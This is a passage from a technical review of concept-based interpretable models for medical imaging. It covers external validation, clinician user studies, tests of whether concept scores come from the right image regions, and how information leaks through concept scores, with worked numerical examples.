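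An ordinary image network trained on the same margin labels fell from 0.95 to 0.68 at Emory and 0.72 at iCAD, so the design of IAIA-BL does not explain the drop. Background tissue is also an unlikely cause, because the image regions that most influenced IAIA-BL were largely on the mass at every site. Moffett and colleagues list differences in patients, scanners and the appearance of tumours as possible causes, but they also suspect the labels. Several radiologists had labelled the Emory margins during routine care, and they may have distinguished "circumscribed" from "indistinct" differently from the Duke radiologist.

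The malignancy results support this suspicion to some extent. The malignancy labels came from biopsies, so they do not depend on how a radiologist judges margins, and the AUROC fell by only 0.10, with overlapping intervals. The diagnosis depends entirely on the margin scores, so these must still carry information about cancer at Emory, even where they barely match the local margin labels. But some of that information could be unrelated to the margin. The Duke radiologist could label a sample of the Emory images to distinguish a change of readers from a failure of the network. If the network matched those labels but not Emory's, the difference between readers would be the main problem.

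A threshold chosen at one hospital may not work at another, even if the model still ranks images well there. Moffett and colleagues chose a cut-off for malignancy on the Duke images and applied it unchanged at Emory. IAIA-BL's false alarms rose from 18 of 42 benign images to 65 of 76, a change that AUROC doesn't measure. A hospital that wants to display concepts as "present" or "absent" also needs to check those thresholds on its own scans.

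### What agreement leaves open

If a concept score matches independent readers at several hospitals about as well as they match one another, the score tracks the finding. A radiologist can then treat the model's "spiculated" label as a reasonable second opinion about the nodule's edge. The score could still come from the wrong part of the image, and agreement with readers does not show that the model used the finding in its diagnosis.

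The breast ultrasound network of Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues illustrates the second problem. Its yes/no diagnosis uses both the image features and the descriptors, and was right for 92% of the test nodules, the same percentage as a version without descriptors. The kappas for the descriptors are good, but they would be just as good if the diagnosis ignored the descriptors.

The same team also tried computing the BI-RADS category from both the image and the descriptors. The image sometimes led to a category that contradicted the descriptors, which made their radiologist distrust the system. They switched to a logistic regression that uses the predicted descriptors and tumour type without the image, followed by a few fixed rules. Unlike the yes/no diagnosis, the category is therefore guaranteed to depend on the listed findings.

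### Finding explanations helpful and being helped by them

Radiologists generally say they want explanations from AI systems. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 42 of 46 participants called explainability a prerequisite for trust. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten nuclear medicine radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI system and were more willing to adopt it with any of three kinds of explanation, including concepts, than without one. These findings are opinions and do not show that explanations make diagnoses more accurate.

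Gallée and colleagues measured both in their 2024 study of Proto-Caps. Six radiologists in Ulm, four of them with more than nine years of experience, rated the malignancy of 36 lung nodules. For 12 nodules they saw only the network's malignancy prediction, for 12 they also saw its concept scores, and for the other 12 they saw the scores and the example images. The network's prediction was wrong for half of the nodules, far more often than in normal use, so that the study could test how radiologists respond to errors.

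Five of the six radiologists found the concept scores fairly helpful for judging malignancy, and three found the example images fairly helpful. Some described the scores as a second opinion or a reminder of the criteria. The radiologists were most accurate with scores and images together when the network was right, but least accurate with that combination when it was wrong. Scores alone made little difference when the network was wrong. The radiologists' confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as the network gave more explanation. Explanations can apparently make a wrong prediction more persuasive, even to people who could check the findings themselves.

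The study is too small to measure the size of this effect. Each type of display had only about six nodules with a wrong prediction, and different displays used different nodules, so some of the differences may be due to harder cases. The radiologists also saw a single slice instead of a full scan and had no patient history, which may have made them easier to sway.

A much larger experiment used members of the public instead of doctors. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to identify fraudulent emails and 342 to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four levels of support:

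| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the answer raised accuracy by two to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant in either task. The concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw them classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This is the opposite of the pattern in Ulm, perhaps because most people know enough about emails to notice a bad reason.

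About a third of those who could change the concepts never did. The others mostly changed concepts that were wrong. In the bird task, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. When the people who made no changes were excluded, accuracy on birds was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. But this comparison is no longer randomized, and people who bother to correct concepts may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

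Larger studies with doctors have mostly tested other kinds of explanation. In dermatology, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports benefits for trust and confidence. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* then measured the performance of 76 dermatologists on 16 images. Dermatology-specific explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI support without explanations.

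In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists reading chest X-rays had a balanced accuracy of 83.8% when they saw heat maps, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's prediction. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. Neither this result nor the one for skin images shows that a list of radiological findings would have the same effect.

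Zhong and colleagues tested IBUS, a system that uses the BI-RADS descriptors each radiologist enters. Eight radiologists read 300 breast ultrasound cases without it, then read them again with it more than two weeks later. Their mean sensitivity rose from 0.679 to 0.740, and their specificity barely changed (0.830 and 0.836). The study had no group that saw an AI prediction without the descriptors, so the benefit may have come from the prediction alone. IBUS by itself had a sensitivity of 0.846, so the radiologists overruled it on many cancers that it had detected.

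The radiologists also agreed more with one another when they used IBUS, with the mean kappa for malignancy rising from 0.517 to 0.612. This is weak evidence that they read the images better, since people who follow the same advice agree more even when it is wrong.

Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), residents and medical students read chest X-rays more accurately when an AI model had filled in a structured report for them, but they were still less accurate than the model alone.

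*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Lower trust can be a good result, as in two studies where clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, are somewhat more positive about concepts. They reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and in several, concept-based or example-based methods improved both opinions and objective results. But they call the evidence "methodologically fragile". They rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the experiment in Ulm.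 They also excluded 90 papers after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

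## Whether a concept is read from the right part of the image

A concept score can agree with radiologists' labels and still rest on the wrong evidence. Suppose most patients with a pneumothorax in a training set already have a chest drain. A network that detects the drain would score well on "pneumothorax" without detecting air around the lung, and would miss untreated patients.

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this kind of dependence when they asked a general image-and-text model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts that most influenced its answer was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, both signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

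A network can also score a concept from other findings that tend to occur with it. If spiculated nodules in the training data usually have poorly defined margins, a blurred edge may be enough to raise the spiculation score. Large size may also raise the score if the larger nodules are more often spiculated.

### Locality

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines its value. For joint space narrowing, this would be the edges of the bones and the gap between them. A concept predictor respects locality if its score depends only on the pixels in that region. Some concepts need the whole image, so any predictor of them meets this requirement.

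Evidence from outside a nodule can make a concept score more accurate, for example when a rib hides part of the nodule's edge. But a radiologist who reads "spiculated, 0.9" assumes the score describes the edge. If the score comes from elsewhere in the image, it is inferred from features that usually accompany spiculated nodules.

Correlated concepts make such guesses easy to learn. Suppose a network knows some other concepts perfectly, and s of their values are clues to the concept it needs. Each clue is present in at least a share β of images and is right with a probability of at least 1 − α. Raman and colleagues show that a predictor using only these clues can have an error rate of at most

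α + (1 − β)ˢ

With four clues, each present in half the images and right 95% of the time, the bound on the error is 0.05 + 0.5⁴, or about 11%. The second term is the chance that no clue is present if the clues occur independently. Radiological findings often occur together, so the real error could be higher.

### Three tests of locality

Raman and colleagues proposed three tests and tried them on drawings, bird photographs and everyday scenes, but not on medical images. Here gⱼ(x) is the score, from 0 to 1, for concept j on image x.

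The first test keeps the pixels in the concept's region and lets a program alter all the others to move the score as far as possible:

max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, where x′ equals x inside the region

The result is the average over all concepts, which Raman and colleagues call "locality leakage". It does not measure leakage of the diagnosis into the concept scores. Their drawings contained up to eight triangles or squares, and each concept was the shape at one position. The shapes were independent, so the networks could not learn to predict one from another. Every network identified all the shapes correctly, yet the program could move the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Neither a penalty on large weights nor training on altered images brought locality leakage below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

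This test is harsh, because the altered images may look unlike anything a scanner would produce. A bad result means that something outside the region could change the score, though this may never happen with real patients. The program may also fail to find the most damaging change, so a good result is not conclusive.

The second test uses only real images. It compares each image's score for a concept with the scores of other images in the dataset that have the same true value for that concept, and records the largest difference. Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced this difference. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for the drawings and 0.14 for the birds and everyday scenes.

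The weakness of this test is that the concept's own region changes along with everything else. Two nodules with the same spiculation grade can have different spicules, and one mislabelled scan can produce a large difference in the score. The test can also miss a shortcut present throughout the dataset. If every patient with a pneumothorax has a drain, swapping one for another will not reveal that the score depends on the drain.

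The third test covers part of the image with a black patch. Covering the concept's own region should change its score considerably, and covering the region of an unrelated concept should hardly change it. These are the average changes for an ordinary CBM and for a concept embedding model:

| Images | Network | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
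| Drawings | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which part was covered. The networks could apparently infer the colour of a covered tail from the rest of the bird. Raman and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned to do this because the tail is not visible in some of the photographs.

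The tests can also disagree. On the drawings, the ordinary CBM did well on the patch test, although the first test could change its scores by the full 1.0. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models partly because this maximum change fell to 0.72 with them. But the patch results suggest that the ordinary CBM is better, since the embedding model's scores changed almost as much when the wrong shape was covered as when the right one was.

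A black patch is unnatural and may affect the score, although patches of average colour gave similar results on the bird images. In a CT scan, a patch that exactly covered a nodule would still show the nodule's size and outline. The test also requires a marked region for every concept, but the LIDC-IDRI readers outlined whole nodules and did not mark their spicules separately.

### Scoring maps against outlines and boxes

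In medical imaging, researchers more often compare a concept's heat map with an outline or box drawn by a radiologist. In the pointing game, the map counts as a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the outline. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area shared by the map's bright region and the outline by the area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. The energy share is the fraction of the map's total brightness that falls inside the outline.

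*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) scores maps against boxes from medical experts, and adds IoU because large regions are easy to hit. For example, a map that is equally bright everywhere has an energy share of 0.25 if the box covers a quarter of the image.

Drexel and colleagues tested the concept maps of RadPRISM, their chest X-ray network, against radiologists' outlines on public images. For an enlarged heart, the maps hit the outline 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for a human reference. The heart is easy to hit because it is large and nearly always in the same place. The maps' hit rate was 74.6% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and 60.0% for fluid around the lung.

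For pneumothorax, the network had an AUROC of 0.973, its best result on these images, but its maps hit the outline only 10% of the time (95% interval 0% to 30%). Another network, CARZero, had a hit rate of 18%. The networks may have been detecting chest drains or something else that accompanies a pneumothorax. But the air often forms a thin rim at the edge of the lung, and a coarse map can easily miss it by a few pixels. In a separate study, radiology residents judged 61% of RadPRISM's pneumothorax maps correct, the lowest figure for any concept but far above the 10% hit rate.

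Better-placed evidence can come with lower classification accuracy. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025) reports that a concept network's maps hit the box around signs of tuberculosis in 60.9% of cases. Refining the network's atlas of concepts raised this to 79.5%, but the original version classified the X-rays better, possibly because it used shortcuts.

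### Using radiologists' marks in training

Outlines can also guide training. In *IAIA-BL* (2021), Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues first trained a prototype network to classify the margins of breast masses on mammograms. Its accuracy was high, but it relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin, so they asked a radiologist to mark the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. The full dataset had 1,136 images from 484 patients, and 516 of those images showed one of the three margin types that the network scores.

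IAIA-BL divides the image into a grid of 14 × 14 cells and compares the features of each cell with 11 prototypes taken from the training images. For each prototype, this gives a map A of how similar each cell is. The average of the brightest 5% of cells becomes the prototype's score, and the network computes the margin type from these scores. For each marked image, training adds a penalty:

Σ ‖m × A‖ for prototypes of the correct margin type + Σ ‖A‖ for the others

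m is 0 inside the radiologist's mark and 1 outside it, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a map. There is therefore no penalty when a spiculated prototype responds to the marked spicules of a spiculated mass, but there is one when it responds to the tissue around them or to anything in a circumscribed mass. For training images that have only an outline of the whole lesion, the penalty applies outside the lesion.

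Barnett and colleagues then measured what share of the brightest 5% of pixels lay in the right place:

| Network | On the lesion | On the marked part of the margin | AUROC for margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.951 |
| Prototype network without the penalty | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.911 |
| Standard network with Grad-CAM | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.947 |

Training with the radiologist's marks moved the evidence onto the lesion without reducing accuracy. But more than half of the brightest pixels were still outside the part of the margin the radiologist had marked. The comparison also favours IAIA-BL somewhat, because its training directly rewarded maps that score well on this measure. A successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), uses prototypes at several scales to capture finer details.

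A model can use the right part of the image and still predict the wrong concept. When Moffett and colleagues tested IAIA-BL at Emory University, its maps stayed largely on the mass, but its margin scores barely matched the local labels.

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) used only an outline of each lesion, because marks as detailed as those for IAIA-BL are expensive. It assigned the concepts for shape, margin and echo pattern to the lesion, and those for shadow or brightening to a band just below it. Training penalised each concept's map for activity outside its zone. The share of map energy inside the lesion rose from 0.149 to 0.815, and the share inside the band rose from 0.099 to 0.585. Because shape, margin and echo pattern share a zone, these figures do not show that the margin score comes from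 the lesion's edge.

The mean AUROC for the concepts rose from 0.741 to 0.771, and the AUROC for the diagnosis rose from 0.869 to 0.892. The diagnostic gain looks fragile, and better maps do not reliably improve diagnosis. When Tonmoy and colleagues trained the network with slightly shrunken outlines, the energy share in the lesion rose to 0.876, but the AUROC for the diagnosis fell to 0.853, below that of the CBM without outlines.

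### Heat maps as evidence

A misplaced heat map can mean that a concept predictor uses the wrong evidence, as Margeloiu and colleagues suspected of early CBMs in 2021, or that the map itself is wrong. Different methods can produce very different maps for the same network. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the energy in a CBM's concept maps fell on the labelled parts of birds. The share was 28% with Grad-CAM, 65% with a sharper variant called Guided Grad-CAM, and 22% with a third method.

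Even maps that the network uses in its own calculation can mislead, because each cell of a prototype map summarises a much larger area of the image than the patch it is drawn over. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) altered only the pixels outside the highlighted box in photographs of birds, and in one example the similarity to the prototype fell by 75%. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) also argues that enlarging a small grid to the size of the image does not show which pixels the network used. IAIA-BL has the same problem, because its penalty controls where the map is bright but not which pixels affect each cell.

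The objection is therefore partly right, and it also applies to maps that look good, since a bright spot on the spicules does not prove that the score depends on them. However, the evidence against concept predictors comes from more than one kind of map. Alshami and colleagues tested six kinds of concept network with all three methods on two other collections of photographs with labelled parts. The average energy share never exceeded 23% on one collection and 10% on the other, although most networks had concept accuracies of at least 96%. Small parts and blurry maps may explain some of the low shares.

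Tests that use no maps support the same conclusion. Alshami and colleagues also used synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute had been replaced with another. The ordinary CBM recognised the new attribute in 28% of cases and stopped reporting the old one in 61%. It had apparently learned which attributes belong to each species, though synthetic pictures may also be harder to read than photographs. Raman and colleagues got a similar result with their patches on real birds. Alshami and colleagues avoid such patches because they can introduce artefacts, but those artefacts would not explain the failures on synthetic pictures.

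When a map highlights the wrong part of an image, the best response is to edit the image and see whether the score changes. Janizek and colleagues did this for skin cancer after their method suggested that a model was relying on the purple ink dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Adding purple dots to pictures of skin raised the predicted chance of cancer in three of the four settings they tried. A developer who suspects that a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains could similarly erase the drain from an X-ray and recompute the score.

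### A lung nodule network with a hard mask

Another approach is to design the network so that parts of the image cannot affect the result. Parveen and Zia did this in November 2026 with a CBM for lung nodules, trained and tested on 764 nodules from 348 patients in LIDC-IDRI. Its input is a single slice through the nodule, divided into 64 square patches. A gate gives each patch a value from 0 to 1, and a value of 0 closes the patch completely. On test images, the gate closed about two thirds of the patches. The network computes six concept scores from the open patches, and a logistic regression computes the chance of malignancy from those scores.

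The network is based on Mamba, a design that reads patches in sequence and keeps a running summary. A closed patch could still influence the result by several routes, for example when the network mixes each patch with its neighbours. Parveen and Zia proved that two steps are enough to block all these routes in a network with one Mamba layer. The gate must set closed patches to zero before the mixing, and the network must give them no weight when it combines patches into concept scores. Gating Mamba's step size is neither necessary nor sufficient, although researchers usually describe the step size as the mechanism that selects Mamba's input.

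They checked the proof on 15 trained networks (five splits of the patients, with three random starts each). When they held the mask fixed and replaced the closed patches with air or extreme noise, the concept scores and the diagnosis did not change. When they removed either of the two steps, the largest changes in log-odds were between 4.1 and 6.0, enough to reverse a confident prediction.

The guarantee barely affected accuracy. The AUROC for malignancy was 0.8425, compared with 0.8428 for the same design without gates. But the gated network was trained with readers' outlines of the nodule for half of the patients. When it was trained without the outlines, its AUROC was 0.804.

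The guarantee also holds only for a fixed mask, but the network computes the mask from the image. Parveen and Zia tested an earlier version, trained without outlines, by replacing the closed patches with air and letting the network compute a new mask. All of those patches opened, and the concept scores changed.

### What the mask explains

If the gates explained the concept scores, they should look different in a network that has learned nothing about the concepts. To test this, Parveen and Zia shuffled the concept and malignancy labels among the training nodules but kept the outlines. The resulting network was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48 for malignancy. Yet its gate maps correlated with those of the properly trained network at 0.993, about the same as the 0.992 between two properly trained networks with different random starts.

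The network also has a separate map for each concept, and these gave the same result, with correlations of 0.753 and 0.750. After Parveen and Zia subtracted what the six concept maps had in common, the remainders from two properly trained networks barely correlated (0.08). The maps show where the nodule is, which the network learned from the outlines, but not where the network finds spiculation as opposed to lobulation.

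The gates also do not show which patches matter most. Parveen and Zia replaced patches with air one group at a time, starting with those ranked highest, and measured how quickly the diagnosis changed. The gates scored 0.905 (higher is better), and a random order scored 0.655. Three methods applied after training scored between 0.927 and 0.937, and the best of them beat the gates in all 15 networks. Parveen and Zia note that this measure may favour methods based on derivatives, which include some of these three.

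They therefore also removed the top 16 patches from every image and trained a new classifier on what remained, so that it was not facing an unfamiliar kind of image:

| Patches removed | AUROC, nodule in the centre | AUROC, nodule off centre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| Random | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Highest gate values | 0.721 | 0.666 |
| Highest values by the best other method | 0.702 | 0.643 |
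| Central square | 0.647 | 0.886 |

A lower AUROC means that the removed patches contained more information about malignancy. When the nodule was in the centre, removing the middle of the image lowered AUROC more than removing the patches chosen by the gates. When the nodule was off centre, removing the gates' patches lowered it far more than removing the central square, so the gates do follow the nodule. If concept maps are tested on centred images, researchers could easily mistake the effect of cropping for an ability of the network.

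Closed patches cannot affect the scores while the mask is fixed, so the mask shows exactly which patches a prediction can depend on. It does not show how much each of the about 20 open patches mattered, if at all. The methods applied after training give closed patches no importance in this network, so a developer could use the mask to limit the candidates and another method to rank them.

This kind of mask could rule out a pacemaker wire or a drain as the direct source of a concept score, but it cannot separate spiculation from a poorly defined margin or from the nodule's diameter, because all three are visible in the same patches.

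## Information that leaks through concept scores

Even if a network computes a concept score from exactly the right part of the image, the score can carry information that the concept's name does not cover. Suppose a network has a single concept, "bone spur", and grades 200 knees as mild or severe:

| Knees | True concept label | Concept score | True diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No spur | 0.1 | Mild |
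| 50 | Spur | 0.6 | Mild |
| 50 | Spur | 0.9 | Severe |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the network's spur findings are all correct, so a radiologist who checked them would see no errors. But the diagnosis predictor can learn that a score above 0.75 means "severe" and so get all 200 diagnoses right. Someone who knew only which knees had spurs could get at most 150 right, because mild and severe knees with spurs have the same true spur label. The other 50 correct diagnoses are due to leakage, the extra information in the exact value of the score.

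The severe knees may score 0.9 rather than 0.6 because they have larger spurs, in which case the score does describe spurs. Or they may have a narrower joint space, which the network has encoded in the spur score because it has no other output for it. The radiologist sees "spur present" in both cases. Confirming the spur on a mild knee can even cause an error, because its score rises from 0.6 to 1 and the diagnosis changes to "severe".

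### Knee networks with a single concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee networks of Koh and colleagues. They used the same X-rays, the same ten concepts and the same concept weight (λ = 1), but trained CBMs with only one concept in the bottleneck. For comparison, they predicted severity from the true value of that concept. These are the RMSEs for severity, averaged over five training runs:

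| Concept in the bottleneck | Joint | Sequential | Independent | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
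| 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

A single finding predicts severity poorly, so even its true value leaves an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint networks also compute severity from a single number, but their errors are only 0.44 to 0.50. That number must therefore contain information about severity that the finding does not. This is clearest for concept 10, whose true value is one of the two least useful. The joint network that uses it is still the most accurate of the ten, and almost as accurate as the joint network with all the concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that "there is no concept bottleneck" in joint training.

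They consider the errors from the sequential networks similar to those from the true values, because the concept predictor never sees the severity grades. But the sequential error is lower than the true-value error for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, while the standard deviation between training runs was below 0.01. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because the scores are continuous and may describe the size of a spur better than the labels, which are whole grades. This extra precision is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.80 to 0.44 in the joint network.

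In the last row of the table, the error with all ten true values is only 0.16, so the ten concepts together almost determine severity, as expected from the definition of the KL grade. The joint network's error of 0.42 must come mainly from predicting the concepts badly, not from missing concepts. The ten-concept network could still leak, since a network can predict concepts badly and leak at the same time. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best achievable with the true concepts, except in networks with a side channel. By that definition, the one-concept joint networks leak heavily and the ten-concept network does not leak at all, although they were all trained the same way.

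Margeloiu and colleagues do not report how well the one-concept networks predicted their concepts. If the scores were far from the labels, a radiologist might have noticed. The experiment therefore shows that information can leak through a concept score, but not that it does so while the score still looks correct.

The same study measured how much each concept contributed to species predictions in CBMs for birds, and compared these contributions with those in a predictor that used the true concepts. The R² was 0.47 for the sequential network and 0.24 for the joint one, so a concept's apparent importance in the joint network was a poor guide to its real importance.

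Heat maps for the bird concepts also highlighted the wrong areas. For "wing pattern", they covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour", none of three methods highlighted the leg, even in photographs where the networks had predicted the concept correctly. The independently trained network had the same problem, although its concept predictor was trained without species labels, so leakage from joint training is not the cause. A more likely cause is that all training photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so a network can infer leg colour from the rest of the bird, as networks apparently did in the patch tests of Raman and colleagues. The heat maps themselves may also be inaccurate, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge.

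### Leakage without joint training

Leakage can occur even when the concept predictor is trained first, rather than jointly with the task predictor. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the images, so both concepts were always absent and their true labels were useless for the task. A sequentially trained network that predicted odd or even from the two concept probabilities alone was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

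Concept scores leak information because a concept probability depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine looks more like a four than a zero does. The true label is "not four" for both, but their scores might be 0.02 and 0.0001, and a diagnosis predictor can use that difference. In the experiment, the "four" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone separated odd from even digits 86% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues found that concepts they defined at random also leaked, and leaked more as their number grew. Schmalwasser and colleagues later found the same with random concepts in post-hoc CBMs.

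A spiculation score could help to predict cancer even among nodules that have no spicules. A large weight on a concept score is therefore not evidence that the finding itself is related to the disease.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues created artificial data from three independent numbers, where the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. Each concept was whether one of the numbers is positive, and they left out the third concept. When exactly one of the first two numbers is positive, the answer depends entirely on the third, so the true labels for the first two predict it no better than chance. Across all cases, predicting the answer from those two labels gives an AUROC of 0.875. A joint CBM with scores for the same two concepts reached 0.999.

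When a model had labels for only two of three unrelated concepts, each of its two scores predicted the third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75. Adding a third score without a label did not fix this. The new score did not consistently learn the missing concept, and it sometimes contained information about the other two. Even when all three concepts had labels, each score predicted the other concepts with an AUROC above 0.6, whereas a score with information only about its own concept would give 0.5.

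### Measuring leakage in bits

The two basic kinds of leakage have definitions in terms of entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures uncertainty:

H(y) = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over the possible diagnoses, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information, I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a), is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives these definitions:

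Task leakage: I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

Inter-concept leakage: I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

Here ĉᵢ is the score for concept i, cᵢ is its true label, and cⱼ is the true label of another concept. Task leakage means the spur score contains more information about severity than the true spur label does. Inter-concept leakage means the spur score contains more information about another finding, such as joint space narrowing, than the true spur label does.

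In the example of 200 knees, a quarter are severe, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether a knee has a spur determines the diagnosis for half the knees, while the rest are equally likely to be severe or not. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so I(c; y) is 0.31 bits. The spur score determines the diagnosis for every knee, so I(ĉ; y) is 0.81 bits. The score leaks because it carries more information about the diagnosis than the presence of a spur does.

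Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) turn the definitions into measures in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Their task leakage score for a concept is

max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

which is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or 0.62, for the spur. Their inter-concept score is similar, but compares the mutual information between two predicted concepts with that between their true labels. Real scores are continuous and rarely repeat exactly, so nobody can calculate these quantities by counting. Parisini and colleagues estimate them from the distances between each case and its three nearest neighbours. If images with similar spur scores nearly always have the same diagnosis, the estimated mutual information is high.

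Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure what the scores add when the true concepts are already known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They train one classifier to predict the diagnosis from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. They estimate leakage as the difference between the two classifiers' average cross-entropies, which for the knees would be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits.

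The two methods can disagree. Parisini and colleagues compare amounts of information, so a spur score that lost some information about spurs and gained the same amount about the joint space could have a task leakage of zero. Makonnen and colleagues' method would detect this substitution if "narrow joint space" were not one of the labelled concepts. But it gives one figure for the whole network, so it does not show which concept leaks.

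Both methods also assume the concept labels are correct. If a reader missed a spur that the network detected, the score would contain more information than the label, and both methods could count this as leakage. Most of the knee concepts have labels from only one reader, so part of any leakage measured on them could come from cases where the network was right and the reader was wrong.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with up to 10,000 cases and 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, but some were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. The choice of classifier made a large difference. Random forests often gave negative estimates, while XGBoost, which builds each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones, was the most reliable.

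### Leakage behind perfect concept scores

Parisini and colleagues also tested whether a network can leak while its concept scores still look correct, a question the one-concept knee networks left open. They jointly trained two CBMs on drawings of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted concepts and classes with an accuracy of 1.000. The team then replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values. The first network was as accurate as a class predictor trained on the true concepts, while the second was 67 percentage points less accurate because it had learned to rely on the exact values of the predicted scores. The leakage scores distinguished the two networks even though their accuracy before the replacement was the same.

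Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The lowest value was for the only medical dataset, 6,498 images of skin lesions with 18 labelled features. A correlation of 0.49 means task leakage accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the loss. The loss is also an imperfect measure of leakage, because it can be zero when leakage is present. In the example with 200 knees, the network would be right on 75% of knees after receiving the true spur labels, and so would the best predictor trained on those labels.

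The experiments point to four causes of leakage:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage was higher when the concept losses had a low weight. Raising λ reduced it, but never to zero, and very high values sometimes made training fail.
- **Scores with too much capacity.** Logits leaked more than probabilities when the true concepts were yes/no values.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
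- **A diagnosis predictor that is too simple.** Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons when a linear predictor had to learn a non-linear rule.

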